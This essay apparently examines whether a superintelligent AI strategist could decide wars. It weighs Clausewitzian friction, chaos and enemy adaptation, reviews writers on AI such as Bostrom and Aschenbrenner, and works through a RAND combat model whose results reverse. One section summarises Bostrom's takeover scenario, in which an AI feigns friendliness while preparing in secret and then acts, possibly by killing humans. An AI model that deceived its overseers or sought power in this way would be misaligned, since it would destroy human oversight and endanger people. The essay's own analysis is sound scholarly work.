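# How far superior intelligence can decide wars: friction, chaos and adapting enemies

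## Why war is said to resist planning

Military theorists have long asked whether superior intelligence can decide wars, and people who debate artificial intelligence now ask it too. A side with far superior intelligence would read the situation faster, weigh more options and make fewer mistakes of reasoning than its enemy. Some writers on AI expect this advantage to decide nearly everything. They have in mind an AI strategist, a general AI system that sets or recommends the conduct of a war across military, political and industrial matters. The classic case against this view comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1831. Writers in his tradition, some of whom now borrow from complexity science, hold that accident, error and a reacting enemy leave too much uncertain for better planning to decide the outcome.

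Commanders plan wars all the time, and some of the plans work, so saying only that "war is too messy to plan" is not much use. The argument needs to be made in detail, starting with the example of a journey by coach.

### Friction, fog and a living enemy

Clausewitz writes that a general's choices look plain to anyone who has not seen war, and that the easiest problem in higher mathematics looks more impressive. He answers, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveller who, towards evening, has two stages left to cover, an easy four or five leagues on a high road with post-horses. At the last station but one, he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then he meets hills and poor roads, the night is dark, and he is glad to reach the next station at all and find a miserable lodging there. Small problems were enough to make the journey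 hard, without an opponent or any dramatic event.

Friction is everything that makes real operations fall short of the plan, such as fatigue, error, weather, broken equipment and false reports. An army suffers from it more than a traveller does because a battalion, which in theory turns smoothly as one piece on its commander's order, is made up of many men. Even the least important of them can cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make delays more likely. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in mud. A machine rubs at only a few points, which an engineer can find, but friction in an army occurs everywhere and constantly interacts with chance, so Clausewitz thought that nobody could calculate its effects. He adds that a commander with an iron will can force his way through the obstacles, but wears out his army in the process.

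"Fog" now usually means uncertainty about the situation, the enemy and one's own forces. The idea is in Clausewitz's *On War*, but the phrase "fog of war" is not, as Kiesling (2001) pointed out in *Military Review*. She finds only one passage that uses fog as an image for uncertainty, but there seems to be a second. In his chapter on the theory of war, Clausewitz compares the facts a commander works from to things seen in twilight, which fog or moonshine makes larger and stranger than they are. He reckons that three quarters of what a commander must take into account is clouded by uncertainty. He also noticed that more knowledge often leaves a commander less certain, which believers in better information can easily miss. Reports arrive gradually, and each one may cast doubt on the plan without telling the commander enough to make a new one.

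Clausewitz concluded that war calls for "a fine and penetrating mind" because so much in it is hidden. A mediocre mind may hit on the truth by luck, but over many decisions its lack of understanding will show. The chapter that makes this argument is a difficulty for anyone who cites him against clever commanders. But it also says that intellect is not enough. Clausewitz observes that very clever people often lack resolution, and that a general's heaviest burden comes less from the enemy than from his own troops, whose inertia he must overcome by will as their strength fails.

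Another reason given is that the enemy reacts. A craftsman works on dead matter, but Clausewitz describes war as an act of will against "a living and reacting force", and compares it to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. He thought that people who looked for laws of war like the laws of mechanics were bound to go wrong. Some theorists of his day had reduced the art of war to bringing superior numbers to a certain point at a certain time, and one had reduced strategy to the angle between an army and its base of supply. Clausewitz criticizes such writers for seeking fixed quantities where everything varies, counting only material things, and considering only one side of the contest.

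### A nonlinear system?

Beyerchen (1992), a historian at Ohio State University, argued in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* that Clausewitz had understood war as what scientists now call a nonlinear system. Beyerchen also argued that readers find Clausewitz's *On War* confusing because they expect a theory to be linear.

In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, so twice the push gives twice the movement. The whole also equals the sum of its parts, so one can divide a problem into pieces, solve each piece and add up the answers. A planning staff relies on this second property whenever it assigns supply, artillery and air support to separate offices. A system that lacks either property is nonlinear. This is often because of feedback, in which the result of a process becomes one of its causes, as when a fire heats the wood beside it and so makes more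 fire.

Several passages in *On War* fit this well. Clausewitz writes that there can be so much tension between two peoples that a trifling motive produces a wholly disproportionate effect, "a perfect explosion". Beyerchen quotes him describing a loop in which a beaten army abandons weapons and loses men to desertion, its morale drops, and the drop brings further losses, so that the effects of a victory grow faster than its size. The fighting can also change the political aim it was meant to serve. Friction works by amplifying small problems, so one man's delay may grow into a disaster, and nobody can tell in advance which man it will be.

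Beyerchen's main example is an image from the end of Clausewitz's opening chapter, which says that theory must hover between popular passion, the play of chance and the policy of the government, in the common translation "like an object suspended between three magnets". Beyerchen connects this with a classroom demonstration. A magnetic pendulum released over one magnet soon comes to rest, but over three equal, evenly spaced magnets it darts about on a long, intricate path that almost never repeats from one release to the next. The apparatus obeys Newton's laws and contains nothing random. Its behaviour is chaotic in the technical sense, which means that tiny differences at the start of a non-random process grow until nobody can predict the outcome.

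The image of the magnets is a lovely illustration but not very good evidence. The German text refers to "points of attraction", as Beyerchen himself notes, and it describes the theory of war, not a war, as hovering between them. It doesn't mention a pendulum. The evidence from a sentence on interaction also depends on the translation. In the modern version that Beyerchen uses, the very nature of interaction is "bound to make it unpredictable". In the older English version, Clausewitz says that reciprocal action "opposes anything like a regular plan". This is a weaker claim, since a commander may foresee a good deal and still be unable to follow a regular plan. The passages on disproportion and feedback support the argument much better than the magnets do.

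Beyerchen denies that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory, and he grants that some relations in war are nearly linear. For example, the less one side demands of its enemy, the less the enemy will usually do to resist, provided that popular passion is not involved. He also allows that one can foresee the general kind of pattern even when the exact path is unpredictable. That concession is larger than it looks, because his demonstration uses three equally strong magnets. If one were far stronger than the others, the demonstration would approach the one-magnet case, in which the bob may still wobble on its way but anybody can predict where it will stop. A very lopsided war may likewise be unpredictable from day to day while its result is not much in doubt.

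### What a better mind could do

Three objections are easily confused here. Friction is the decay of plans in execution. Chaos makes outcomes impossible to foresee. Adversary adaptation is an enemy's change of tactics, equipment or aims in reply to what works against it. These can occur separately. The traveller had friction but no opponent. The pendulum is chaotic but free of the fatigue and false reports that cause friction in war. In chess, every piece goes exactly where the player sends it, yet a good move brings a reply designed to spoil it. War combines all three, but they set different limits on intelligence.

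A planner who expects friction can allow for it. He can send ahead for horses, leave slack in the timetable, prefer a simple plan to an ingenious one, and make a new plan quickly when the old one slips. Clausewitz wanted generals to understand friction so that they could overcome it where possible and not expect a precision that it rules out. Armies also reduce friction through training, discipline and inspections. More thought cannot remove what remains, because tired men march slowly whoever planned the route. But having less friction than the enemy may be enough to give a side an advantage.

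Chaos makes prediction hard because the starting point is not known exactly, and better reasoning does not supply that knowledge. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whom Beyerchen quotes, had already seen that prediction fails in an unstable system when knowledge of the present is only approximate, as it always is outside mathematics. So even a perfect reasoner has a prediction horizon, a time after which errors in the initial knowledge make the forecast useless. Better measurement extends the horizon only slowly, because the errors multiply. A superior mind would do better to depend less on long forecasts. It could choose plans that turn out tolerably in many futures, correct course as news comes in, and steer towards situations stable enough to calculate.

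Beyerchen's own account of chance suggests another way superior intelligence could help. Beyerchen takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré the idea that chance takes several forms. Sometimes a great many small causes combine, and statistics can describe the result. Sometimes a cause too small to notice has a large effect. And sometimes events look like luck only because of human limits. People cannot study the whole world at once, so they study parts of it separately and are surprised when two parts interact. A mind that could consider more of a war together, including the harvest, the railways and the quarrels inside an allied cabinet, should suffer fewer surprises of this last kind. That would be a real gain, but its size is hard to estimate from theory, because nobody knows how many of the surprises in war come from studying the parts separately and how many from causes too small for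 anyone to notice.

The enemy would still adapt even if every unit carried out its orders on time and the staff knew next month's weather. Foresight can help somewhat here. Clausewitz writes that the opponent's will is "not an entirely unknown quantity", because what it is today indicates what it will be tomorrow, and that each side works out the other's designs from its character, measures and situation. On this view, planning is still possible because a good plan already accounts for the enemy's likely replies, and a cleverer side might also achieve its aim before the enemy is ready to reply. But a plan has to work against a particular enemy, and theory deals only with classes of cases. The enemy also does not need to be as clever as its attacker, because it knows what has just hit it and can try one remedy after another until something works. Unlike a chess player, it can also change the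 game. Beyerchen remarks that war has no fixed rules and that opponents often try to alter what rules there are. How long an advantage lasts against an adapting enemy has to be measured, and the drone war in Ukraine has begun to provide data.

### Winning battles and deciding wars

The strength of each objection depends on the level of war. In the definitions that Beyerchen quotes, tactics concerns the form of a single engagement and strategy concerns the use of engagements. Soldiers now place an operational level between the two, and Military Strategy Magazine warns that "strategy" in Clausewitz often includes what people today would call operations or campaigns. In current usage, the tactical level is about winning engagements, the operational level about linking them into campaigns, and the strategic level about using campaigns to reach political aims.

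Clausewitz concluded that "it is easier to make a theory for tactics than for strategy". Junior commanders have few ends and few means to consider, and they can see most of the facts. Higher up, physical results matter less than their effect on people's wills, and the difficulties are greatest for the commander-in-chief. If he was right, a superior planner will gain most reliably in tactics, where success does least to decide the war. It might win nearly every engagement and find that its victories had stirred up resistance that would otherwise have stayed dormant, or that neutral states had joined in to restore the balance, as Clausewitz expected them to do once a war had begun. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz*, each side responds to the other at the tactical, campaign and national levels. After a lost battle, an army can adopt a new drill,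 its high command can change the campaign, and its government can find a new ally.

Intelligence still matters in strategy. For Clausewitz, the first and most decisive act of judgement is to recognise what kind of war one is entering, and not to mistake it for something it cannot be. That decision is made in an office, away from the accidents of the battlefield, and a government would gain more from reliable advice against starting a hopeless war than from any number of well-run battles. Nor are the higher levels of war always less predictable. The accidents of a hundred skirmishes may average out, making the campaign easier to forecast than any one of them, unless the campaign depends on a single bridge.

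Here, an advantage is therefore decisive if it is large enough to settle a war's political outcome, not only an engagement. Requiring a permanent result would exclude almost every victory in history. Clausewitz says that even the final result of a war is seldom absolute, because the defeated state often regards it as a passing evil that politics may later repair. A looser standard would count every successful ambush as decisive. Clausewitz describes an enemy's power of resistance as the product of its available means and the strength of its will. Good planning can make it easier to destroy the means, but its effect on the will is much less certain, and sometimes the will hardens.

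### New tools, new friction

Technology has removed some of the friction that armies faced in 1815, such as lost riders and wet powder, and added new kinds. A radio is faster than a messenger, but it needs batteries, and the enemy can jam it or listen in. In an article for CSIS, a Washington think tank, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen suggests more broadly that AI tools meant to lift the fog of war may add friction inside the organisations that use them, especially where people already disagree about war aims or the chain of command. Senior commanders with a live view of the battlefield, whom he calls "tactical generals", will be tempted to run small units from afar. Junior leaders will have to judge under fire whether to trust a machine's advice, and their choices may have strategic consequences. If the link fails, officers used to instructions will have had little practice in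 deciding for themselves.

Johnson bases this on reasoning about how organisations behave, not on measurements, and he leaves open how the pressures from above and below would combine. Better tools might still reduce friction on balance. But he gives at least one case where technology that improved a commander's view also created a new weakness. In 2009, Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to break into unsecured video feeds from American Predator drones.

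## The argument that a general AI would outthink human commanders

Writers who expect AI to dominate war seldom explain how it would run a campaign. Most of them have a larger question in mind, such as whether an AI system could seize power for itself, or which country will build the most capable system first. Anyone who wants to test the claim about strategy has to piece it together from several works. It comes out roughly like this:

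1. Someone will build an AI system that far exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy.
2. Governments and commanders fight wars much less well than their forces would allow, and poor thinking explains most of the shortfall.
3. The side that owns the system will have the information, the forces and the discipline to carry out its better plans.
4. The advantage will be large enough to survive friction, chance and the enemy's replies, which may include building a similar system.
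5. Therefore the side with the AI strategist will settle the political outcome of the war in its favour.

The conclusion is plausible if the four premises hold. But none of the writers discussed here defends all four, and some of the best-known passages are about a different claim.

### What the main texts claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Bostrom calls any of these abilities a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. It would be surprising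 if a side with such a strategist lost a war, but mostly because the definition sets such a high threshold. It doesn't show how much a system would gain if it were merely better than the best general staff.

Bostrom's takeover story also combines the abilities. An AI system improves itself, perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it lacks, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts, possibly by killing the humans at the outset. So the story gives no reason to think that strategizing alone would be enough in a war between two armed states. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning, states this chapter's premise as an AI having "the cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on earth. That premise depends heavily on the physical means, which a strategist who only gives advice does not supply.

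Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom suggests that a "wise singleton" (a patient, internally coordinated agent with no opponents) could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with quite modest abilities. This doesn't support the idea that a clever but weaker side could win a war, because that side would face an opponent.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that slightly better brains gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answers that brains grew much more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Elephants are far cleverer than mice but have not conquered them, and he asks whether the same might be true of AI systems and people. One participant in the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had few of the capabilities of modern humans because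 they lacked the knowledge and tools that later generations built up. An AI system would start with much of that knowledge, so it might turn intelligence into power faster than early humans did. Still, the argument for an AI strategist holds only if greater intelligence brings much greater power, which is uncertain.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a more military account in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His argument rests almost entirely on research and manufacturing, with little role for better generalship. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories would then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He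 also expects superhuman hacking, and sensors good enough to find the quietest nuclear submarines, so that even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the weaker side. He thinks a lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, could be enough, and compares it with the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the limits of science and "the many frictions" could slow things down, but he means obstacles to research and production, not the muddy roads and false reports that Clausewitz described. His worry about espionage is a bigger problem for the premise that the advantage will last. He expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or even the trained systems, from American laboratories unless security improves. If he is right, an enemy could close much of the gap without matching American research.

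Writing in a military journal, Compagnoni (2023) asked in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* what would become of Clausewitz's theory if a machine far surpassed human intelligence. He imagines the machine approaching Laplace's demon, a hypothetical being that knows the position and motion of everything and can calculate the future. Such a commander would adjust to events at once and never slacken. Compagnoni grants that nonlinear dynamics make perfect knowledge impossible, but concludes that the machine "would suffer no friction compared to humans".

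An AI commander would avoid the friction that arises in a human commander's mind, because a machine does not get tired or lose its nerve. But rain would still delay a marching battalion, as in Clausewitz's example. Replacing the battalion's men with robots would remove some causes of delay and add others, because robots break down and run out of power.

Compagnoni also speculates that two perfectly rational AI commanders might compare their strengths, agree on who would win, and each destroy its own forces accordingly, without a battle. Clausewitz had dismissed such a "war by algebra" because people fight with passion. Compagnoni recognizes that the scheme fails if the opponent is human and refuses to accept the result, or if a human superior overrules the machine. This seriously limits any strategist, because a war ends when one side stops resisting, and the side that is expected to lose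 may decide to fight on.

### Six ways to turn intelligence into victory

Outthinking an enemy can mean forecasting better, planning better, deciding faster, coordinating more units, deceiving the enemy or inventing new weapons. Friction, chaos and adaptation affect some of these abilities much more than others.

| Route | Friction | Chaos | Adversary adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts | False and late reports spoil the starting data | Sets a prediction horizon | The enemy changes the behaviour that the forecast assumed |
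| Better plans | Units carry them out late or badly | Plans with many dependent steps fail first | The enemy looks for replies that spoil the plan |
| Faster decisions | Troops and supplies still move at their own pace | Matters less, because shorter forecasts are enough | A quick side may act before the reply is ready |
| Coordination of many units | Falls inside the force, but dependence on communications grows | Small failures can still spread | The enemy attacks the communications |
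| Deception | The enemy may never notice the false signal | The enemy's reaction may have unforeseen effects | The enemy learns to distrust similar signals |
| Invention of weapons | Slows testing, production and training | Has little effect on a wide technical gap | A counter may take years, unless the enemy steals the design |

A general AI's intelligence would help least with forecasting, because of the prediction horizon. Speed is more promising, since a headquarters that can make a new plan every hour needs to predict only a short way ahead. American officers often describe this using the "OODA loop", in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to complete the cycle faster than his opponent.

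The value of deciding faster depends on how long it takes to act. If deciding takes time *d* and executing takes time *e*, faster decisions can speed up the whole cycle by at most a factor of (*d* + *e*)/*e*. Suppose a brigade needs two hours to decide and ten to move. A machine that decides instantly shortens the cycle from twelve hours to ten, which is useful but not overwhelming. In missile defence, the decision might take twenty seconds and the launch five, so the same machine would make the cycle five times as fast. Fast thinking should therefore help most in engagements between machines, and much less in moving an army or persuading a parliament.

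Deception is unusual because it exploits the enemy's uncertainty. The deceiver has to work out what a particular commander already believes and which false report would fit, and a more intelligent system ought to be good at this. Social manipulation, which is also on Bostrom's list, goes further. A system that could persuade an ally to leave a coalition, or a garrison to surrender, would act directly on the enemy's will, which good planning affects only indirectly. An argument for an AI strategist could give this more weight than Aschenbrenner does. But governments that have been fooled once become suspicious, sometimes even of sincere offers.

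All three objections are much weaker against invention. If one side's missiles have twice the range of the other's, it can win despite mediocre plans and late orders. The enemy can disperse its forces, hide them or copy the weapon, but it may need years to develop a countermeasure, whereas it may counter a new tactic within weeks. In that case, however, the weapon wins the war, and an ordinary general staff could use it. An argument based on new weapons is therefore about science and industry, and Aschenbrenner could be entirely right about automated research even if Compagnoni was wrong about automated command.

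Advocates answer the objection that war is unpredictable with an analogy to chess. A spectator can be almost certain that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move, and one might likewise expect a superintelligent strategist to win without knowing how. This reply is sound as far as it goes, as the pendulum with one dominant magnet illustrates. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster without a queen and both rooks would probably lose to a decent club player. Whether a superintelligent strategist would win a war therefore depends on how many divisions, factories or allies a given amount of strategic skill can replace. The argument for an AI strategist relies on that number being large, but it can't be worked out from chess.

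### Does the strategist have to be general?

Machines already beat people at many single tasks. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, gives the example of tracing a mortar round to its origin and starting return fire within seconds. He thinks such narrow systems leave people in charge of war, partly because a small change in the task can make the systems fail. IBM's Watson excelled at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but a change to one simple rule would have left it unable to compete until programmers adjusted its code. In Zweibelson's view, a system that could devise strategies, conduct diplomacy and manage a whole defence department better than any human would be "entirely different".

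The case for generality is strongest where decisions involve several departments. A government deciding whether to attack in spring needs to know how many shells its factories will deliver, where the enemy keeps his reserves, how an ally's election will go and what losses the public will accept. Specialised tools could estimate each of these separately, but the answers affect one another. An attack with heavy losses might swing the ally's election, and the new government might stop sending shells. A narrow system built for logistics would not account for this. A general system could analyse the whole chain, and so avoid some of the surprises that Beyerchen blamed on piecemeal study.

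Greater intelligence may also make the system's advice harder to follow. Zweibelson suggests that an advanced AI might develop ideas about war that people could not grasp. A president might then be told to abandon a city for reasons that nobody on his staff could check. Chess players accept baffling moves from a computer because they have seen computers win thousands of games. Wars are too few and too different to provide such a record, so a government might sensibly refuse even excellent advice. The premise that the AI strategist's side will carry out its plans becomes harder to defend as the plans become stranger.

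Other military writers want specialised tools, with a human staff to combine the results. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University Press, recommends AI as a tool and regards human judgement as indispensable. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that AI-enabled command systems spread thinking across a network of people and machines as well as speeding up the old process. According to the monograph's foreword, an advantage in decisions "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation" but from systems that keep people responsible, show how uncertain their outputs are and adapt better than the enemy.

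This view has much in its favour. Finding targets, routing lorries and checking whether a plan leaves enough fuel are separate jobs, and an army can buy a tool for each without waiting for a general AI. Military staffs exist to combine the results. Some of the remaining choices depend on values rather than intelligence. A government has to decide how many lives a province is worth, and a more intelligent machine would not find the answer in the data.

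Relying on people to combine the work of specialised tools can slow planning, though the delay will vary. If logistics and intelligence officers need three days to reconcile their figures, a system that does both jobs could save almost three days, but it would save no time if the plan can't start until lorries arrive. To attribute a gain to the system's generality, one would have to show that a competent staff with the same specialised tools could not have achieved it.

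Companies that sell military AI make bolder promises. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write on behalf of Scale AI, which has an interest in the claim because it develops planning systems for the US military. They promise "enduring strategic superiority" and say that commanders will be able to out-think the adversary, like a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They offer no trial results to support this. The comparison is also misleading, because a chess move is complete as soon as the player makes it, while a general's orders still have to be carried out. Issuing three orders for each of the enemy's gives him three moves only if his troops can execute them in that time.

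Even so, Scale proposes teams of specialised agents rather than one all-purpose strategist, and Tadross and Jonker say the advantage comes from these teams. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using their own tools. Some would check suspicious sensor readings, and others would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a course of action (a worked-out plan for a given task). Scale sells this kind of system, so its preference is not independent evidence against a general one. The design also blurs the line between specialised and general AI, because one language model can read a political report, call up a route planner and draft an order. Such a model can discuss many subjects but may depend on narrow tools for the calculations that matter most.

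### Hunter and Bowen's objection

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, call predictions that AI will make or assist command decisions "dangerously wrong". They argue that command needs a form of inference that machine learning does not provide, so more data or computing power would not help.

Induction draws a general expectation from observed cases. An officer who has seen bridging equipment arrive at a river before ten crossings will expect another crossing when it arrives again. Abduction looks for the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. Suppose the officer now sees the equipment standing in the open in daylight, although this enemy normally hides it. The enemy may be careless or in a hurry, or he may want it seen because he means to cross somewhere else. The officer cannot arrive at these explanations by counting past crossings,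 or work out that way which of them fits an enemy who is trying to mislead him. Hunter and Bowen hold that war demands abduction at both the tactical and strategic levels, that machine learning relies on induction, and that one cannot replace the other. Johnson likewise argues that command in complex and uncertain conditions takes much more than plentiful data and "inductive machine logic".

Training data is another difficulty. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but it could fight millions of wars only in simulations, which build in their designers' assumptions. Hunter and Bowen cite research finding that generative models trained on their own output get worse over successive generations unless they also receive enough fresh data from the real world.

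Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is Turing complete, which means that players could in principle arrange the cards to imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can always work out who will win. Presumably war cannot be completely calculated either.

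Undecidability only rules out a method that works for every possible position, and human generals have no such method either. The proof does not stop a good *Magic* player from winning most of his games. Like any commander, an AI strategist would need to judge the situations that actually arise better than the enemy does, which does not require a complete solution.

The argument from abduction is stronger, but how a system learns does not by itself show what it can do afterwards. People also acquire much of their judgement from experience, and few would conclude that they can only extrapolate. Language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 regularly do something that looks like abduction. When an unfamiliar program crashes, they suggest a cause, change the code to test it, and try another explanation if the crash persists. They may only be recombining explanations that people have written down, but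 officers also learn from written cases, and a commander would care more about whether an explanation was right than where it came from. This makes it hard to maintain that training on data rules out abduction in principle.

Hunter and Bowen's scope is also narrower than their title suggests. They equate machine learning with narrow AI, and remark in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. In saying so, they deny that anyone will build an AI strategist, but give no argument that one would lose. Nor do they reject every military use of AI. The topics of their interview on Angry Planet's *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* include its "very real military uses", alongside the claim that "targeting things is a command decision". If choosing targets is already command, though, their objection also applies to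 some specialised tools, and limiting AI to narrow jobs does not avoid it.

AI's success with software does not prove that it would outthink human commanders. A programmer can test a guess in seconds and try again with little risk, and no enemy is planting false evidence about the bug. A commander may have three reports, one of which the enemy planted, and may have to risk a battalion to find out which. A fair test of Hunter and Bowen's claim would give an AI system similarly unreliable evidence, against an opponent who knew how it reasoned and could change his methods between trials.

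## A 1991 combat model in which small changes reverse the result

Before a battle, an army can test on a computer whether another battalion is worth its cost by running the same simulated battle with and without it. Three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, found that such comparisons can mislead. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) studied a simple model, with no randomness, in which a side that received more troops sometimes did worse. They traced these reversals to chaos, as in Beyerchen's pendulum over three magnets. The chaos came from sending for reinforcements when a battle was going badly, as real commanders do.

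If wars behave like this, there is a limit to what an AI strategist can foresee, however intelligent it is. The model is small enough to work through by hand, which makes it useful for testing how firm that limit is.

### The rules of the battle

William Vinyard, a US Marine officer, rebuilt the model for a master's thesis, and Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, sets out all its rules. Two forces, Blue and Red, fight in steps. If *B* and *R* are their current numbers of troops, their numbers one step later are:

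*B*(next) = *B* − *R*/2048

*R*(next) = *R* − *B*/512

Under Lanchester's square law, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. A Blue soldier removes 1/512 of an enemy per step and a Red soldier 1/2048, so a Blue soldier is four times as deadly. Vinyard suggests picturing Blue as a small force in prepared positions and Red as a larger one attacking it. The law is called "square" because numbers count for more than quality. Blue's fourfold advantage in quality makes up for only a twofold disadvantage in numbers, so 100 Blue troops would fight 200 Red troops to a draw.

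The sides also follow fixed rules about when to ask for help and when to give up.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for reinforcements if | *R*/*B* is 4 or more, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | *R*/*B* is 2.5 or less, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Reinforcements | Up to five blocks of 300 troops, each arriving 70 steps after the call | The same |
| Withdraws, and so loses, if | *R*/*B* is 10 or more, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | *R*/*B* is 1.5 or less, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

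At every step the program first decides about reinforcements, then about withdrawal, and then subtracts the losses.

### Ten more troops and a defeat

This battle is not in Vinyard's thesis, but its outcome follows from his rules. Suppose Blue starts with 100 troops. It calls for help when it has fewer than 80 left or when Red outnumbers it four to one, and it withdraws when it has fewer than 70. Three different Red forces attack it.

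| Red starts with | Blue calls for help | Help is due | Without help, Blue falls below 70 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Step 143 (below 80 troops) | Step 213 | Step 219 | Blue |
| 340 | Step 125 (below 80 troops) | Step 195 | Step 190 | Red |
| 350 | Step 103 (outnumbered 4 to 1) | Step 173 | Step 184 | Blue |

Increasing Red's force from 300 to 340 troops helps Red, as expected. Blue loses men faster and withdraws five steps before its reinforcements are due. But with 350 troops, Red loses. It reaches a four-to-one advantage while Blue still has about 83 men, which triggers Blue's other rule for calling reinforcements. Blue therefore calls for help 22 steps earlier than it did against 340 troops, while the ten extra attackers bring its collapse forward by only six steps. The 300 reinforcements now arrive in time, giving Blue about 372 troops against Red's 321, and Red withdraws.

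The thresholds turn a small difference in strength into a large difference in timing. *Dynamical instability in combat models*, a later paper on the same kind of model, also attributes some of the instability to timing problems at the moment a side crosses a threshold. In this battle, Red wins if it starts with between roughly 320 and 345 troops, and loses if it starts with slightly fewer or slightly more.

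Vinyard ran the model for 69,451 combinations of starting forces. Much of the resulting map is orderly. If Blue starts with 900 troops, for example, Red loses with fewer than about 2,800 and wins with more. But if Blue starts with 450, the winner changes many times as Red's starting force grows from 700 to 1,800. Analysts call a model non-monotonic when adding strength to one side can make its result worse. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND report, explains that this troubles them because many modellers claim to know which of two forces would do better, though few claim to predict how a battle will end. If the results can reverse, even the claim about which force would do better fails.

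The reversals can also mislead automated planning. A program that searched this model for a good Red attack on 100 defenders could find the winning band around 340 and advise a commander with 350 men to leave ten behind. A more powerful search would find more such quirks, and no real enemy is likely to reproduce them.

### The prediction horizon

The battle above ends too soon for tiny errors to grow much, so Vinyard used a version of the model without the withdrawal rule, in which both sides kept fighting and reinforcing. He ran the same battle with different numbers of decimal digits and noted when the results diverged. With the 17 digits of ordinary computer arithmetic, the simulation stayed accurate for about 3,278 steps. After that, rounding had changed the ratio between the forces by more than one, which is enough to make a side call for reinforcements in one run and not in the other.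 Each extra digit kept the simulation accurate for only about 224 more steps. The original RAND runs lasted 200,000 steps, and Vinyard estimates that following one of them accurately would take nearly 900 digits.

A general formula explains this pattern. In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows exponentially, so that after time *t* it is about ε*e*^(λ*t*), where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

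*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Ganguly's *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) states it in this form, with an extra constant that does not change the argument. Suppose errors double every day, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If a commander can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one, his horizon is ln 100 / ln 2, or about 6.6 days. Sensors 1,000 times more accurate would add ln 1,000 / ln 2, or about 10 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 10. Vinyard's battle follows the same rule. Its errors grow tenfold every 224 steps, so they double about every 67.

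Faster reasoning does not appear in the formula. A better understanding of the enemy's army would reduce ε, because part of the initial error comes from misunderstanding how things work, but the horizon would grow only logarithmically. The tolerance δ is more promising, because a planner has some choice about it. A plan that still works when the error is ten times larger extends the horizon by 3.3 days, as much as tenfold better sensors would, and it may require only an extra day in the timetable.

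In some systems, better measurement may help even less. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes a paper in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that certain fluids with motion on many scales have a finite prediction horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. Errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so measuring ever smaller ones extends the forecast by less and less. Wars also involve many scales, from a single rifleman to an alliance, but this does not prove that they behave like Lorenz's fluids.

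### Better commanders and random losses

Critics of the RAND model soon pointed out that its simulated commanders make stupid decisions. In the battle against 340 attackers, Blue withdraws when 300 fresh troops are five steps away. According to Vinyard, the analyst Cooper proposed in 1994 that the withdrawal rule should count reserves as well as the troops already fighting, and found that this removed the reversals from the part of the model he examined. Under his rule, Blue would hold on in the small battle until step 195, when it would have about 369 troops to Red's 308 and Red would withdraw. Two other critics, Huber and Tolk, found that rules that took account of a side's mission removed most of the irregular behaviour.

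This is a modest point in favour of intelligence. An ordinary officer who remembered that help was coming would have avoided that defeat without predicting anything 200 steps ahead. But Dewar and colleagues warned that larger and more complex models can also show these effects, and a large model has many more rules to repair. In their 2002 summary of the thesis in the bulletin Phalanx, Vinyard and his adviser Thomas Lucas mention a force-planning study for the Pentagon's 1997 defence review, in which more capability sometimes appeared to lead to worse outcomes in a large, established model.

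Another proposed remedy was to add randomness, since real commanders don't call for help at exactly 80% strength and real units don't lose men at a constant rate. Some analysts expected random variation to smooth out the reversals, but others, including two of the model's inventors, produced an example in which it made them worse. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) found that the result depends heavily on where randomness is added and how much.

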